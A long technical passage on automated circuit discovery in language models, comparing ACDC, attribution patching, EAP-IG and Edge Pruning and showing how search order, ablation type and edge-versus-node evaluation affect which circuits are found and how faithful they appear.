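GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of edges, too many to examine by hand, so researchers use search algorithms to choose the edges of a circuit. A search usually returns one circuit, but an edge's presence in it does not prove that the edge is necessary. Whether the algorithm keeps an edge depends partly on what it deleted before testing that edge, and repeated searches of the same model can return circuits with few edges in common.

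### How ACDC deletes edges

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the whole graph and tries to delete one edge at a time. To score a subgraph H, it runs the model on the clean prompt but gives every deleted edge its value from the corrupted prompt. It then compares the resulting next-token probabilities with the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

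D(H) = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / P_H(t))

Here P(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, P_H(t) is the probability that the subgraph gives to it, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. D(H) is zero when the two probabilities match for every token. The algorithm averages D(H) over the prompts.

1. Let H be the full graph, and list its nodes from the output back to the input.
2. Take the next node on the list and choose one of its incoming edges.
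3. Delete that edge temporarily and recompute D(H).
4. If D(H) has risen by less than a threshold τ, make the deletion permanent. Otherwise, restore the edge.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

The order in step 2 is a free choice. Conmy and colleagues went from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, and they report one experiment in which the order affected the result.

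The threshold limits the damage from each deletion, not the total, so small losses can accumulate. ACDC also accepts any deletion that improves the score. Deleting the negative name movers in the IOI circuit improves the logit difference, so ACDC could not recover those heads when Conmy and colleagues used that score. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

ACDC's results can closely match manual work. On the greater-than task, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which the earlier manual study had also found. But it is sensitive to its settings. On two transformers compiled with Tracr, it did poorly when patching in values from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuit perfectly with zero ablation.

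### Two redundant edges, tested by hand

In the copying network, B and C both copy A, and either copy is enough to produce the output. The same behaviour results from

y = min(B + C, 1),

which has the advantage that the output depends only on a sum, as it does when components write to a residual stream. A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. For a network with a single number as its output, the fall in y can replace the KL divergence. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and ACDC happens to test B's edge first.

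| Edge tested | Already deleted | y without the edge | Further fall in y | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → y | None | 1 | 0 | Delete |
| C → y | B → y | 0 | 1 | Keep |
| A → C | B → y | 0 | 1 | Keep |
| A → B | B → y | 1 | 0 | Delete |

The result is the circuit A → C → y. If ACDC tests C's edge first, the result is A → B → y. Only the testing order determines which circuit it finds. In the intact network, neither B → y nor C → y is necessary on its own, and the second one tested becomes necessary only because ACDC has deleted the first. An edge that ACDC keeps is therefore conditionally necessary, given the edges already deleted when it was tested.

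ACDC does not retest the edges it keeps. With a pass-or-fail test of faithfulness, this is harmless if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that if removing an edge breaks a large subgraph, removing it also breaks any smaller subgraph inside it. Without monotonicity, the search can keep edges the task doesn't need. For example, in Niels and Iván's model with two cancelling constants, ACDC keeps both constants under zero ablation, although deleting both together would do no damage. When it patches in values from a corrupted prompt instead, which leave a constant unchanged, it deletes both.

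The order also matters in a trained model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on the IOI task in GPT-2 small several times with the same threshold, changing only the order of the heads within each layer. With values from corrupted prompts, the circuits averaged 353 edges and 91% accuracy. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, 174 appeared in all of them, so about half of a typical circuit depended on an arbitrary ordering. Under zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and only 302 of the 6,951 edges found in at least one circuit appeared in all of them.

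### Faster ways to choose edges

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of every edge from two forward runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. For an edge from u to v,

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇L,

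where z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. L is the task measure with its sign reversed, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. The experimenter keeps the k edges whose scores are furthest from zero.

EAP estimates the effect of patching, which is a large change, from a gradient, which describes the effect of a very small one. In the copying network, B + C is 2 on the clean prompt, and changing it slightly leaves y at 1, so the gradient is zero. Both edges therefore score zero, and EAP finds neither. EAP also can't use KL divergence from the intact model as its measure, because that divergence is at its minimum before anything is patched, and the gradient there is zero for every edge.

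Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this problem by combining EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They replace the single gradient with the average of m gradients, measured at evenly spaced points on a straight line from the corrupted input's embeddings to the clean one's:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m

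Here z and z′ are the two sets of embeddings. Five steps were enough in their experiments. In the copying network, the five points give B + C the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The output responds to small changes only at the first two points, so each edge scores 2/5 and EAP-IG finds both edges.

Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) treats edge selection as a single optimisation problem. Each edge has an adjustable weight that mixes its clean value with a replacement. Training adjusts all the weights together to switch off as many edges as possible while keeping the output close to the full model's. Training uses random noise and a random starting point, so different runs can produce different sets of edges.

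| Method | How it assesses an edge | Edges into y that it keeps in the copying network |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | By patching it after earlier deletions | Whichever it tests last |
| EAP | From its gradient on the clean prompt | Neither |
| EAP-IG | From gradients averaged between the two prompts | Both |
| Edge Pruning | By adjusting all edges together | Either one, depending on the random start |

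These methods rank differently depending on how success is measured. Syed and colleagues scored each method by how well it recovered circuits that people had found by hand, and EAP beat ACDC on two of three tasks. Yet EAP approximated patching poorly. Its scores explained only 27% of the variation in the edges' true patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain.

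Hanna and colleagues instead measured faithfulness on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP throughout. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because many of their heads had no incoming edges. The other methods avoided this by including the edge from the input to the first layer's MLP (MLP 0). On IOI, however, both gradient methods stalled at about 60% faithfulness with the logit difference as the metric, while circuits chosen by actual patching soon passed 80%. Chen, Jin and colleagues also found that EAP's IOI circuits performed much worse than ACDC's at the same size, and they report that optimisation-based methods like Edge Pruning tend to do better than either.

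Recovering a circuit that researchers found by hand is a doubtful standard for judging a search method. Conmy and colleagues warn that these reference circuits probably include unneeded edges and omit important ones. The standard also penalises a method for finding a different circuit that works just as well.

### Important nodes do not determine the important edges

Knowing which nodes matter is not enough to tell which of their connections carry the signal. When its underlying search selects nodes, *Certified Circuits* builds the circuit by joining every pair of them. If A affects the output only through B, both nodes matter, but joining every pair of nodes adds a useless edge from A to the output. A node search can also miss edges that matter, as it would in the cancelling network, where the large effects of A's two edges nearly cancel.

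In GPT-2 small, one pair of IOI circuits found by Chen, Jin and colleagues shares 64% of the nodes that appear in either circuit, but only 4.1% of the edges. The smaller circuit uses 68% of the model's nodes and 3.6% of its edges. If its nodes were spread evenly through the model, including every edge between them would bring in about 46% of the model's edges. Doing this for both circuits would also make them look more alike than they are.

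Hanna and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared the circuit for naming a capital's country with the circuit for naming a thing's category, such as gems for diamonds. The two circuits share 58% of their nodes. The category circuit recovers 61% of the performance on the capital task, but the capital circuit recovers only 20% on the category task.

### Different circuits for one task

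Hanna and colleagues expected that a circuit that is both faithful and complete "should be relatively unique". In 2025 Méloux and colleagues tested this in networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. According to Yavuz's summary in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), several circuits usually reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. An unreliable search could not explain this variety, because the enumeration was exhaustive. However, the networks were trained on toy tasks and may not resemble language models.

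Nobody can enumerate the edge sets of GPT-2 small. Chen, Jin and colleagues instead trained a search to avoid circuits it had already found. They built on DiscoGP, an optimisation method that looks for circuits able to work when every other edge is set to zero. They call such circuits sheaves. Their search minimises

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap.

The first three terms favour circuits that perform the task, have few edges and leave the rest of the model unable to perform it. The last term penalises each edge that belongs to an earlier circuit.

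On IOI, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both with 100% accuracy. They share 96 edges, which is a small overlap but about twice the 46 or so that random sets of those sizes would share. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits reached at least 91% accuracy with overlaps of 5% to 11%. Without the overlap penalty, pairs from different random starts overlapped by 19% to 26%.

Removing either IOI circuit from the full model reduces accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. This is surprising, because removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place. Either some of the 96 edges they share are crucial, or the model's other edges interfere with the second circuit when the first is missing.

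There is good evidence that some shared edges are crucial. When the researchers ran the search 20 times, the circuits together used 7,382 edges and had only 11 in common. Those 11 edges alone achieve over 90% accuracy, so they can do most of the task by themselves, at least when the measure is accuracy.

The measure probably exaggerates how interchangeable the circuits are, because it counts a circuit as correct whenever it scores the right name above the wrong one, even if the margin is far smaller than the full model's. When Chen, Jin and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with a loss that measured only the task's answer, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6%. When the circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. A circuit that must reproduce more of the model's behaviour has fewer alternatives, although even then the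 circuits were far from identical.

### A circuit with three edges

The researchers then searched the 11-edge core for the smallest circuit that still worked. They found a chain of three edges that runs from the input to MLP 0, from MLP 0 to the value input of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. The chain achieves 86.7% accuracy.

Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which works against the right answer in the intact model. In this circuit, it probably helps favour "Mary" by suppressing "John" more. The circuit has no edges into the head's queries or keys, so the head has no information for favouring one position and should attend to all of them equally. It suppresses the names it attends to, and "John" appears twice while "Mary" appears once. If this explanation is right, these edges are sufficient for the task but don't show how the intact model does it.

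To find out whether the edges are necessary, Chen, Jin and colleagues removed them from the otherwise intact model.

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The model can still perform the task when any one of these edges is cut, but not when any two are cut together. The size of the drop after the second cut is hard to explain because the edges form a single chain, which the first cut already breaks. The second cut must therefore disable something that compensated for the first.

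Hanna and colleagues found that a small agreement circuit needs the edge from the input to MLP 0 to be faithful, yet removing that edge alone from the full model lowers IOI accuracy by just 0.1 percentage points. An edge can be essential to a small circuit because the circuit lacks alternatives that the full model has.

Removing all three edges from the IOI circuits already found reduced their average accuracy to 52.3%. The researchers then barred the edges from a new search and found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy. The group therefore seems hard to avoid, even though each edge is dispensable on its own. They found accurate circuits without the three edges only by splitting the task according to whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause. They conclude that the group looks indispensable only when IOI is treated as one task. But each half is also easier,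 because if the repeated name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by always choosing the second name, without detecting the repetition. The circuits found for each half may therefore not be other ways of doing the original task.

### What the theorem assumes

Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a theorem that faithful circuits with low overlap exist. It rests on strong assumptions:

- Each edge adds a separate term to the residual stream, and there are no normalisation layers.
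- The effects of the edges on the logits approximately add.
- The full model's top logit leads the others by at least γ on every prompt, and pruning changes no logit by as much as γ/2.
- Two edge sets with low overlap make almost the same contribution to the logits.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the last assumption, because two circuits with nearly the same effect on the logits will produce the same tokens if the top token's lead is large enough. Showing that such a pair exists is harder, and the proof attempts it by counting. It sorts all circuits of a given size into bins by their effects on the logits. If there are more circuits than bins, at least two must share a bin and so have similar effects. If one bin contains enough circuits, two of them must also have low overlap.

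For GPT-2 small, this counting argument guarantees such pairs only for small tests. The edges in the proof are the whole contributions of the model's 156 heads and MLP blocks, so there are at most about 2^152 circuits of any one size. Even with only two bins for each logit on each prompt, the bins outnumber the circuits once the test includes more than 152 logits (the two names' logits on 76 prompts). Such pairs may still exist in larger tests, but the argument doesn't guarantee them, so the case for non-uniqueness in language models rests on the experiments.

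### Testing every subset of a group of neurons

Searches over edges examine only a tiny fraction of the possible circuits. Yavuz made an exhaustive test feasible by limiting it to 12 MLP neurons, which have 4,096 subsets. The test used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the first step alone. Across three small models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer (Simba in this example) in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did.

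Changing the answer rarely required the whole group. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident, occurring in 13 of 15 cases with a logit margin below 4 and in 4 of 13 cases above it. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results and treats the pattern as exploratory.

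These experiments show that there are several ways to change a model's answer, but the model may still have only one circuit that produces it. If A feeds into B and B feeds into the output, patching either A or B breaks the behaviour, so two patches with no component in common can disrupt the same circuit. Yavuz's result therefore undermines the claim that a model's answer changes only when all 12 neurons change, but it leaves open whether separate groups of neurons could each support the correct answer.

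### When a new search finds nothing

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) give the strongest contrary evidence in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*. They used EAP-IG to find circuits with at least 85% faithfulness in four models, and repeating the search on different samples of prompts gave circuits that overlapped by 80% to 100%. They were studying how models anticipate a person or a thing. For example, "The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" calls for an inanimate cause. They measured this by taking the average logit of several hundred nouns for people and subtracting the average for several hundred inanimate nouns.

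Punzo and colleagues removed the 20 highest-ranked edges from each full model, then searched the remaining graph for another circuit. In a separate test, they deleted the whole original circuit before searching again.

| Model | Faithfulness of the original circuit | Full model without the top 20 edges | Best new circuit without the top 20 edges | Best new circuit without the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
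| GPT-2 small | 0.862 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.879 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.00007 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.856 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.00003 |

The damage was specific to the top 20 edges. The researchers removed many other sets of 20 highly ranked edges, and faithfulness never fell below 0.58. For these models and this task, the top 20 edges are jointly necessary, and no small backup circuit appeared when they were removed.

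The new search adds less to this conclusion than it seems to. If the full model has almost no faithfulness without the top 20 edges, a smaller circuit within what remains can succeed only if the other edges were interfering with it. The figures in the third and fourth columns are nearly the same, so there was little such interference. Punzo and colleagues also acknowledge that a backup might appear under a different objective or with different prompts, or might be spread over a much larger set of edges.

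A failed search after deletion does not show that the original circuit was unique, because deleting a circuit removes every edge in it, including any that all working circuits share. The connection from the input to MLP 0 is among the most important edges in the animacy circuits, and other circuits may need it too. The overlap penalty in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* is less strict than deletion because it lets the search keep a shared edge that is valuable enough. When Chen, Jin and colleagues barred their three core edges completely, their search on the full IOI task also failed. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a task can depend on a small group of edges that is hard to replace even if the rest of the circuit can be built in many ways.

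The high overlap between Punzo and colleagues' repeated searches does not rule out other circuits either. EAP-IG contains no randomness, so it will tend to pick the same circuit given similar prompts, even if many others would work. The circuits also depend on how the task is defined. When the researchers kept the same sentences but used names instead of common nouns as the answers, the new circuits overlapped with the originals by about 40% to 70%. They describe their result as a robust circuit for the behaviour, "but not *the* circuit for animacy".

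### Keeping only the stable edges

If a circuit changes when the prompts change slightly, one remedy is to keep only the edges that stay the same. *Certified Circuits* applies this idea to any existing search method. The experimenter deletes each prompt from the dataset with probability p, runs the search on the remaining prompts, and repeats this 1,000 times. An edge stays in the circuit if the search selects it in more than a fraction τ of the runs, after allowing for sampling error. If the search rejects it that often, the edge is certified as outside the circuit. Edges that meet neither threshold receive no certificate, and the final circuit omits them.

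The method comes with a guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, each certified decision stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r prompts, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋.

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single prompt. Covering 59 changes at the same τ requires deleting about 99% of the prompts in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

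On GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the underlying search, the most accurate circuits reached 100% accuracy with or without certification, but certification shrank the IOI circuit from 30% of the model's edges to 13% and the greater-than circuit from 4% to 1%. Many edges in the uncertified circuits were therefore unnecessary for accuracy, and the search had included them because of the particular prompts used.

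An edge can be stable without being necessary, though. If ACDC always tests B's edge first in the copying network, it will delete that edge and keep C's on every sample of prompts. Certification would then place C's edge inside the circuit and B's outside it, although the two are interchangeable. The guarantee covers changes to the prompts, but not to the search order, the replacement values or the method.

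Stability also doesn't show that a component carries information specific to the task. In another experiment, Yavuz found that zero-ablating 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B reduced the model's margin on questions about capital cities by 27%. The effect held on rephrased and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same on every question.

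### Necessity without uniqueness

Claims of single necessity are about the intact model, so they do not require a circuit to be unique. An indispensable edge must also be singly necessary. In the three-edge experiment, the single cuts showed that none of the edges was singly necessary for IOI accuracy, so none is indispensable for it. This conclusion does not require searching for an alternative circuit or splitting the task.

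A circuit's edges can still be jointly necessary when the circuit is not unique. Removing either of the two large IOI circuits reduces accuracy to about chance, even though the circuits share few edges. Showing that the model fails without one circuit therefore does not rule out that it also fails without a very different one.

When a search such as ACDC keeps an edge, that is evidence only that the edge was necessary given the edges the search had already deleted. Comparing repeated searches can narrow down which edges might be indispensable, because an edge missing from even one sufficient circuit is ruled out. Eleven edges appeared in all 20 IOI circuits, but at least three of them, the edges of the small chain, did not appear necessary in the simpler test of removing one edge from the full model.

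## One circuit tested by its components and by its connections

Researchers often describe a circuit as a set of connections but test it as a set of components. They ablate the components outside the circuit and let those inside send their output anywhere, including along connections outside the circuit. A different test keeps only the circuit's connections, and the same circuit can score far higher or far lower on it.

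### Which connections each test leaves intact

Bayat Makou and colleagues define the two tests for a circuit C, which is a subset of the model's edges. To cut an edge means to replace what it carries with the sender's output on the corrupted prompt. Edge-level evaluation cuts every edge that is not in C. Source-level evaluation starts from the components that send at least one of the circuit's edges:

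V_C = {u : C contains an edge u → v for some v}

The component test keeps every edge that leaves a component in V_C, whether or not the edge is in C, and cuts the edges that leave other components. In both tests, a kept edge carries whatever its sender computes in the current run.

Suppose a small model has an input I, a component A, two later components B and D that run in parallel, and an output y. Its circuit is the chain I → A → B → y.

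| Edge | In the circuit? | Edge-level evaluation | Source-level evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I → A | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| A → B | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| B → y | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| I → B | No | Cut | Kept |
| I → D | No | Cut | Kept |
| I → y | No | Cut | Kept |
| A → D | No | Cut | Kept |
| A → y | No | Cut | Kept |
| D → y | No | Cut | Cut |

Edge-level evaluation keeps three of the nine edges, and source-level evaluation keeps eight. The source-level score depends only on which components send edges, so two circuits with the same senders always get the same score, however different their connections are. Such cases are probably common, because circuits tend to share more components than connections. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies language models that grade text, found greater overlap in components than in connections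 for every pair of tasks it compared in Gemma-3-12B.

The same choice arises when an experimenter removes the circuit. Cutting the circuit's edges removes only its three connections. Ablating components A and B removes everything they send, including A → D and A → y, which are not in the circuit. If those extra connections help the model, testing by component makes the circuit's connections look more sufficient when kept and more necessary when removed.

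### Six choices behind one score

Miller and colleagues tested how much such choices affect a circuit's faithfulness. They describe an ablation by six choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, a head's separate inputs, neurons, or smaller features |
| Component type | Nodes, edges or whole paths |
| Replacement value | Resample, mean, zero or random noise |
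| Token positions | All positions, or only particular ones |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Direction and set together determine what a good circuit should do in the test.

| | Patch the circuit | Patch everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, corrupted values | The behaviour should disappear | The behaviour should survive |
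| Corrupted run, clean values | The behaviour should return | The model should keep failing |

Two of these tests measure whether the circuit can produce the behaviour. One restores the circuit in a corrupted run, and the other corrupts everything else in a clean run. The first is less strict because a restored component sends its clean output to every later component, including those outside the circuit. Corrupting every edge outside the circuit prevents this.

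### The IOI circuit under different ablations

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of connections between heads at particular token positions. But their faithfulness score of 87% came from a test by node, with mean ablation. Miller and colleagues varied this test and scored each version by

logit difference recovered = 100% × (circuit's logit difference) / (full model's logit difference).

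A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a score below zero means the circuit favours the wrong name.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower, though the difference is statistically significant only for nodes |
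| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Use prompts that introduce the repeated name first, rather than second | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt, instead of dividing one average by the other | Substantially higher |

The version of the test closest to Wang and colleagues' description of their circuit cuts edges and distinguishes between token positions. Its median score is well over 100%, so the named connections are enough to favour the right name, but they favour it more strongly than the full model does. This counts against the circuit because faithfulness means matching the model.

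The last change in the table affects only how the percentage is calculated. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%.

Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single procedure. The middle half of the scores spanned up to about 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. The score has no upper limit because the full model's logit difference can be arbitrarily close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. Otherwise, large errors in opposite directions could cancel and give a circuit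 a good score.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness on one prompt is highly non-monotonic, so it does not improve steadily as a circuit grows. Scores over many prompts are more informative about the function that a circuit computes. A circuit can agree with the model on one prompt by coincidence, so a single prompt is a weak basis for choosing or rejecting it. However, a wide spread of scores over the whole set of prompts is still evidence that the circuit and the model compute different things.

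### Two more circuits and a model with a known answer

Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits that had been identified by hand. The Docstring circuit, which Heimersheim and Janiak found in a four-layer attention-only transformer, predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. They tested its nodes with resample ablation. Compared with their result, testing the circuit's edges gives a less favourable result with resample ablation and a more favourable one with mean ablation. The replacement value can therefore determine whether a circuit scores better when tested by its edges or by its nodes. Scores were also low when the test kept only the token positions named in the circuit, which suggests that the circuit's heads are also important at other positions.

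The Sports Players circuit in Pythia-2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model gives about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resample ablation pushes accuracy below chance, to 0%, for both the fully ablated model and the circuit, because the corrupted prompt names an athlete from a different sport and so supplies a wrong answer. The circuit's result does not refute the original work, which aimed to locate where the model recalls the fact rather than to find a complete circuit.

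Miller and colleagues also used a Tracr model, whose circuit is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. A head in the second layer has an edge from the input and uses it only for the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the edge appears necessary. Resample ablation preserves it, because the positions are the same in both prompts, so the edge appears dispensable.

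This explains why ACDC did poorly on Tracr models with corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues searched with resample ablation but judged the results against the edges needed under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues judged results against the edges needed under resample ablation instead, and adapted two other search methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

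The paper recommends testing a circuit by its edges if it is defined as a set of edges, and at specific token positions if it specifies them. For most other choices, it says there is no single correct answer, because the ablation partly defines the task. For example, under zero ablation, a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) has to include the components that determine that a name should come next, whereas mean ablation already provides that information.

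### Formal tests of published circuits

There is no set faithfulness score that a circuit must reach to count as faithful. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits at the level of edges.

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher on a random prompt. The test allows the circuit's chance to differ from one half by up to 0.1.
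- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should change the circuit's score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and then removed edges from those paths.

Two of the six circuits come from Tracr models. The other four are the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small and the Docstring and induction circuits in small transformers.

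| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass means only that the data did not contradict the ideal, not that the circuit meets it. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal. The independence test also checks for a statistical relationship, not for damage. A remaining model that solved every prompt by the same margin would pass, because a constant score cannot vary with anything else.

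The minimality test removes edges from a circuit after the rest of the model has been ablated, so it tests whether each edge is necessary under that condition. The failures show that many edges in the published circuits are not. About 50% of the edges in the greater-than circuit and 20% of those in the IOI circuit could be removed without reducing faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness did not fall steadily as Shi and colleagues removed more of its edges, which they link to heads that make the right answer less likely.

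Because these ideals are strict, Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. They then removed each of the four circuits from trained models and, for comparison, removed random circuits of the same size. When the random edges came only from outside the published circuit, removing the published circuit did significantly more damage in all four cases. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, this was still true for induction, IOI and greater-than, but not for Docstring. One possible explanation is that every edge in a circuit is essential, so removing a random set that includes a few of those edges does as much damage.

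For IOI and greater-than, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the whole model, but only under resample ablation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same when they ablated the IOI heads, because the remaining heads then pushed the output toward the wrong name. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

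Bayat Makou and colleagues compared source-level and edge-level evaluation in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target word, which an induction head can do by copying it from earlier in the prompt. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated five words with random ones.

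The study tested whether models use different circuits for rare and common words. The researchers sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three samples of prompts for each condition in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits. On average, the circuits kept 31% of the edges in the smallest model and 3% in the largest. In the four larger models, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy when tested at edge level.

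Circuits for different bands contained different edges but served the same function. Edges that appeared in only one condition had an accuracy of about zero by themselves. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added these edges to the core, the set of edges found in all five conditions, accuracy on other bands rose 81% to 97% as much as it did on the band the edges came from. They call structural differences without matching functional differences "phantom specialization".

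They scored the core at both levels. The first column of the table averages the full model's accuracy over the five conditions.

| Model | Full model | Whole circuits, edge level | Core, source level | Core, edge level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
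| Pythia-1.4B | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.12 |

The core scores between 0.51 and 0.99 at source level but only between 0.12 and 0.62 at edge level. In every model, the core's source-level score is within two percentage points of the full model's accuracy. Source-level evaluation therefore keeps so many useful connections that it barely tests which edges are in the core.

The largest gap, 85 percentage points in Pythia-1.4B, is for a deliberately incomplete core, so it does not represent the usual error in testing a finished circuit. Whole circuits in the four larger models score between 0.88 and 0.96 at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 0.12 to their average.

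The core does badly at edge level partly because the edges shared by several working circuits may not form a working circuit themselves. In the copying network, one circuit runs from the input through A and B to the output, and another runs through A and C. They share only the edge from the input to A, which doesn't reach the output on its own. Larger language models may contain more such alternatives, so searches agree on fewer edges. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the whole circuits.

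Repeated searches on the same band also found different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits, compared with 68% to 73% in Pythia-70M. Yet the circuits worked equally well. On the prompts used for another search, a circuit's accuracy averaged 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on its own prompts, depending on the model.

### Checks on the result

The researchers repeated the comparison with EAP-IG, which ranks edges by gradients. With as many edges as the ACDC circuits, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. This is probably because EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so the highest-ranked edges may not form connected routes. Its circuits needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to reach half of the full model's accuracy. They overlapped with the ACDC circuits by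 28% to 60%. They also showed little specialisation by band, with accuracy at most 4.6 percentage points higher on their own band than on the others.

To test whether the procedure could detect a functional difference at all, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer disrupted only copying, while ablating the MLP blocks after that layer disrupted only use of the table. In one model, for example, ablating the heads lowered copying accuracy from 100% to 0% but left accuracy on the memorised rule at 100%.

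The same search procedure detected this difference in all six models. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and transferred almost perfectly between samples. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, and adding the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they use different kinds of components, but this check doesn't establish that ACDC finds the correct edges, because nobody knows which edges these models use.

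The pattern also held for subject-verb agreement. In the matched comparison between word-frequency bands, edges specific to one band produced 94% to 99% as much gain on other bands as on their own. The advantage for a circuit's own band was statistically significant only in Pythia-410M, where it was 1.9 percentage points. But the researchers did not repeat the source-level comparison on this task, so the evidence for the large gap between levels comes only from the copying task.

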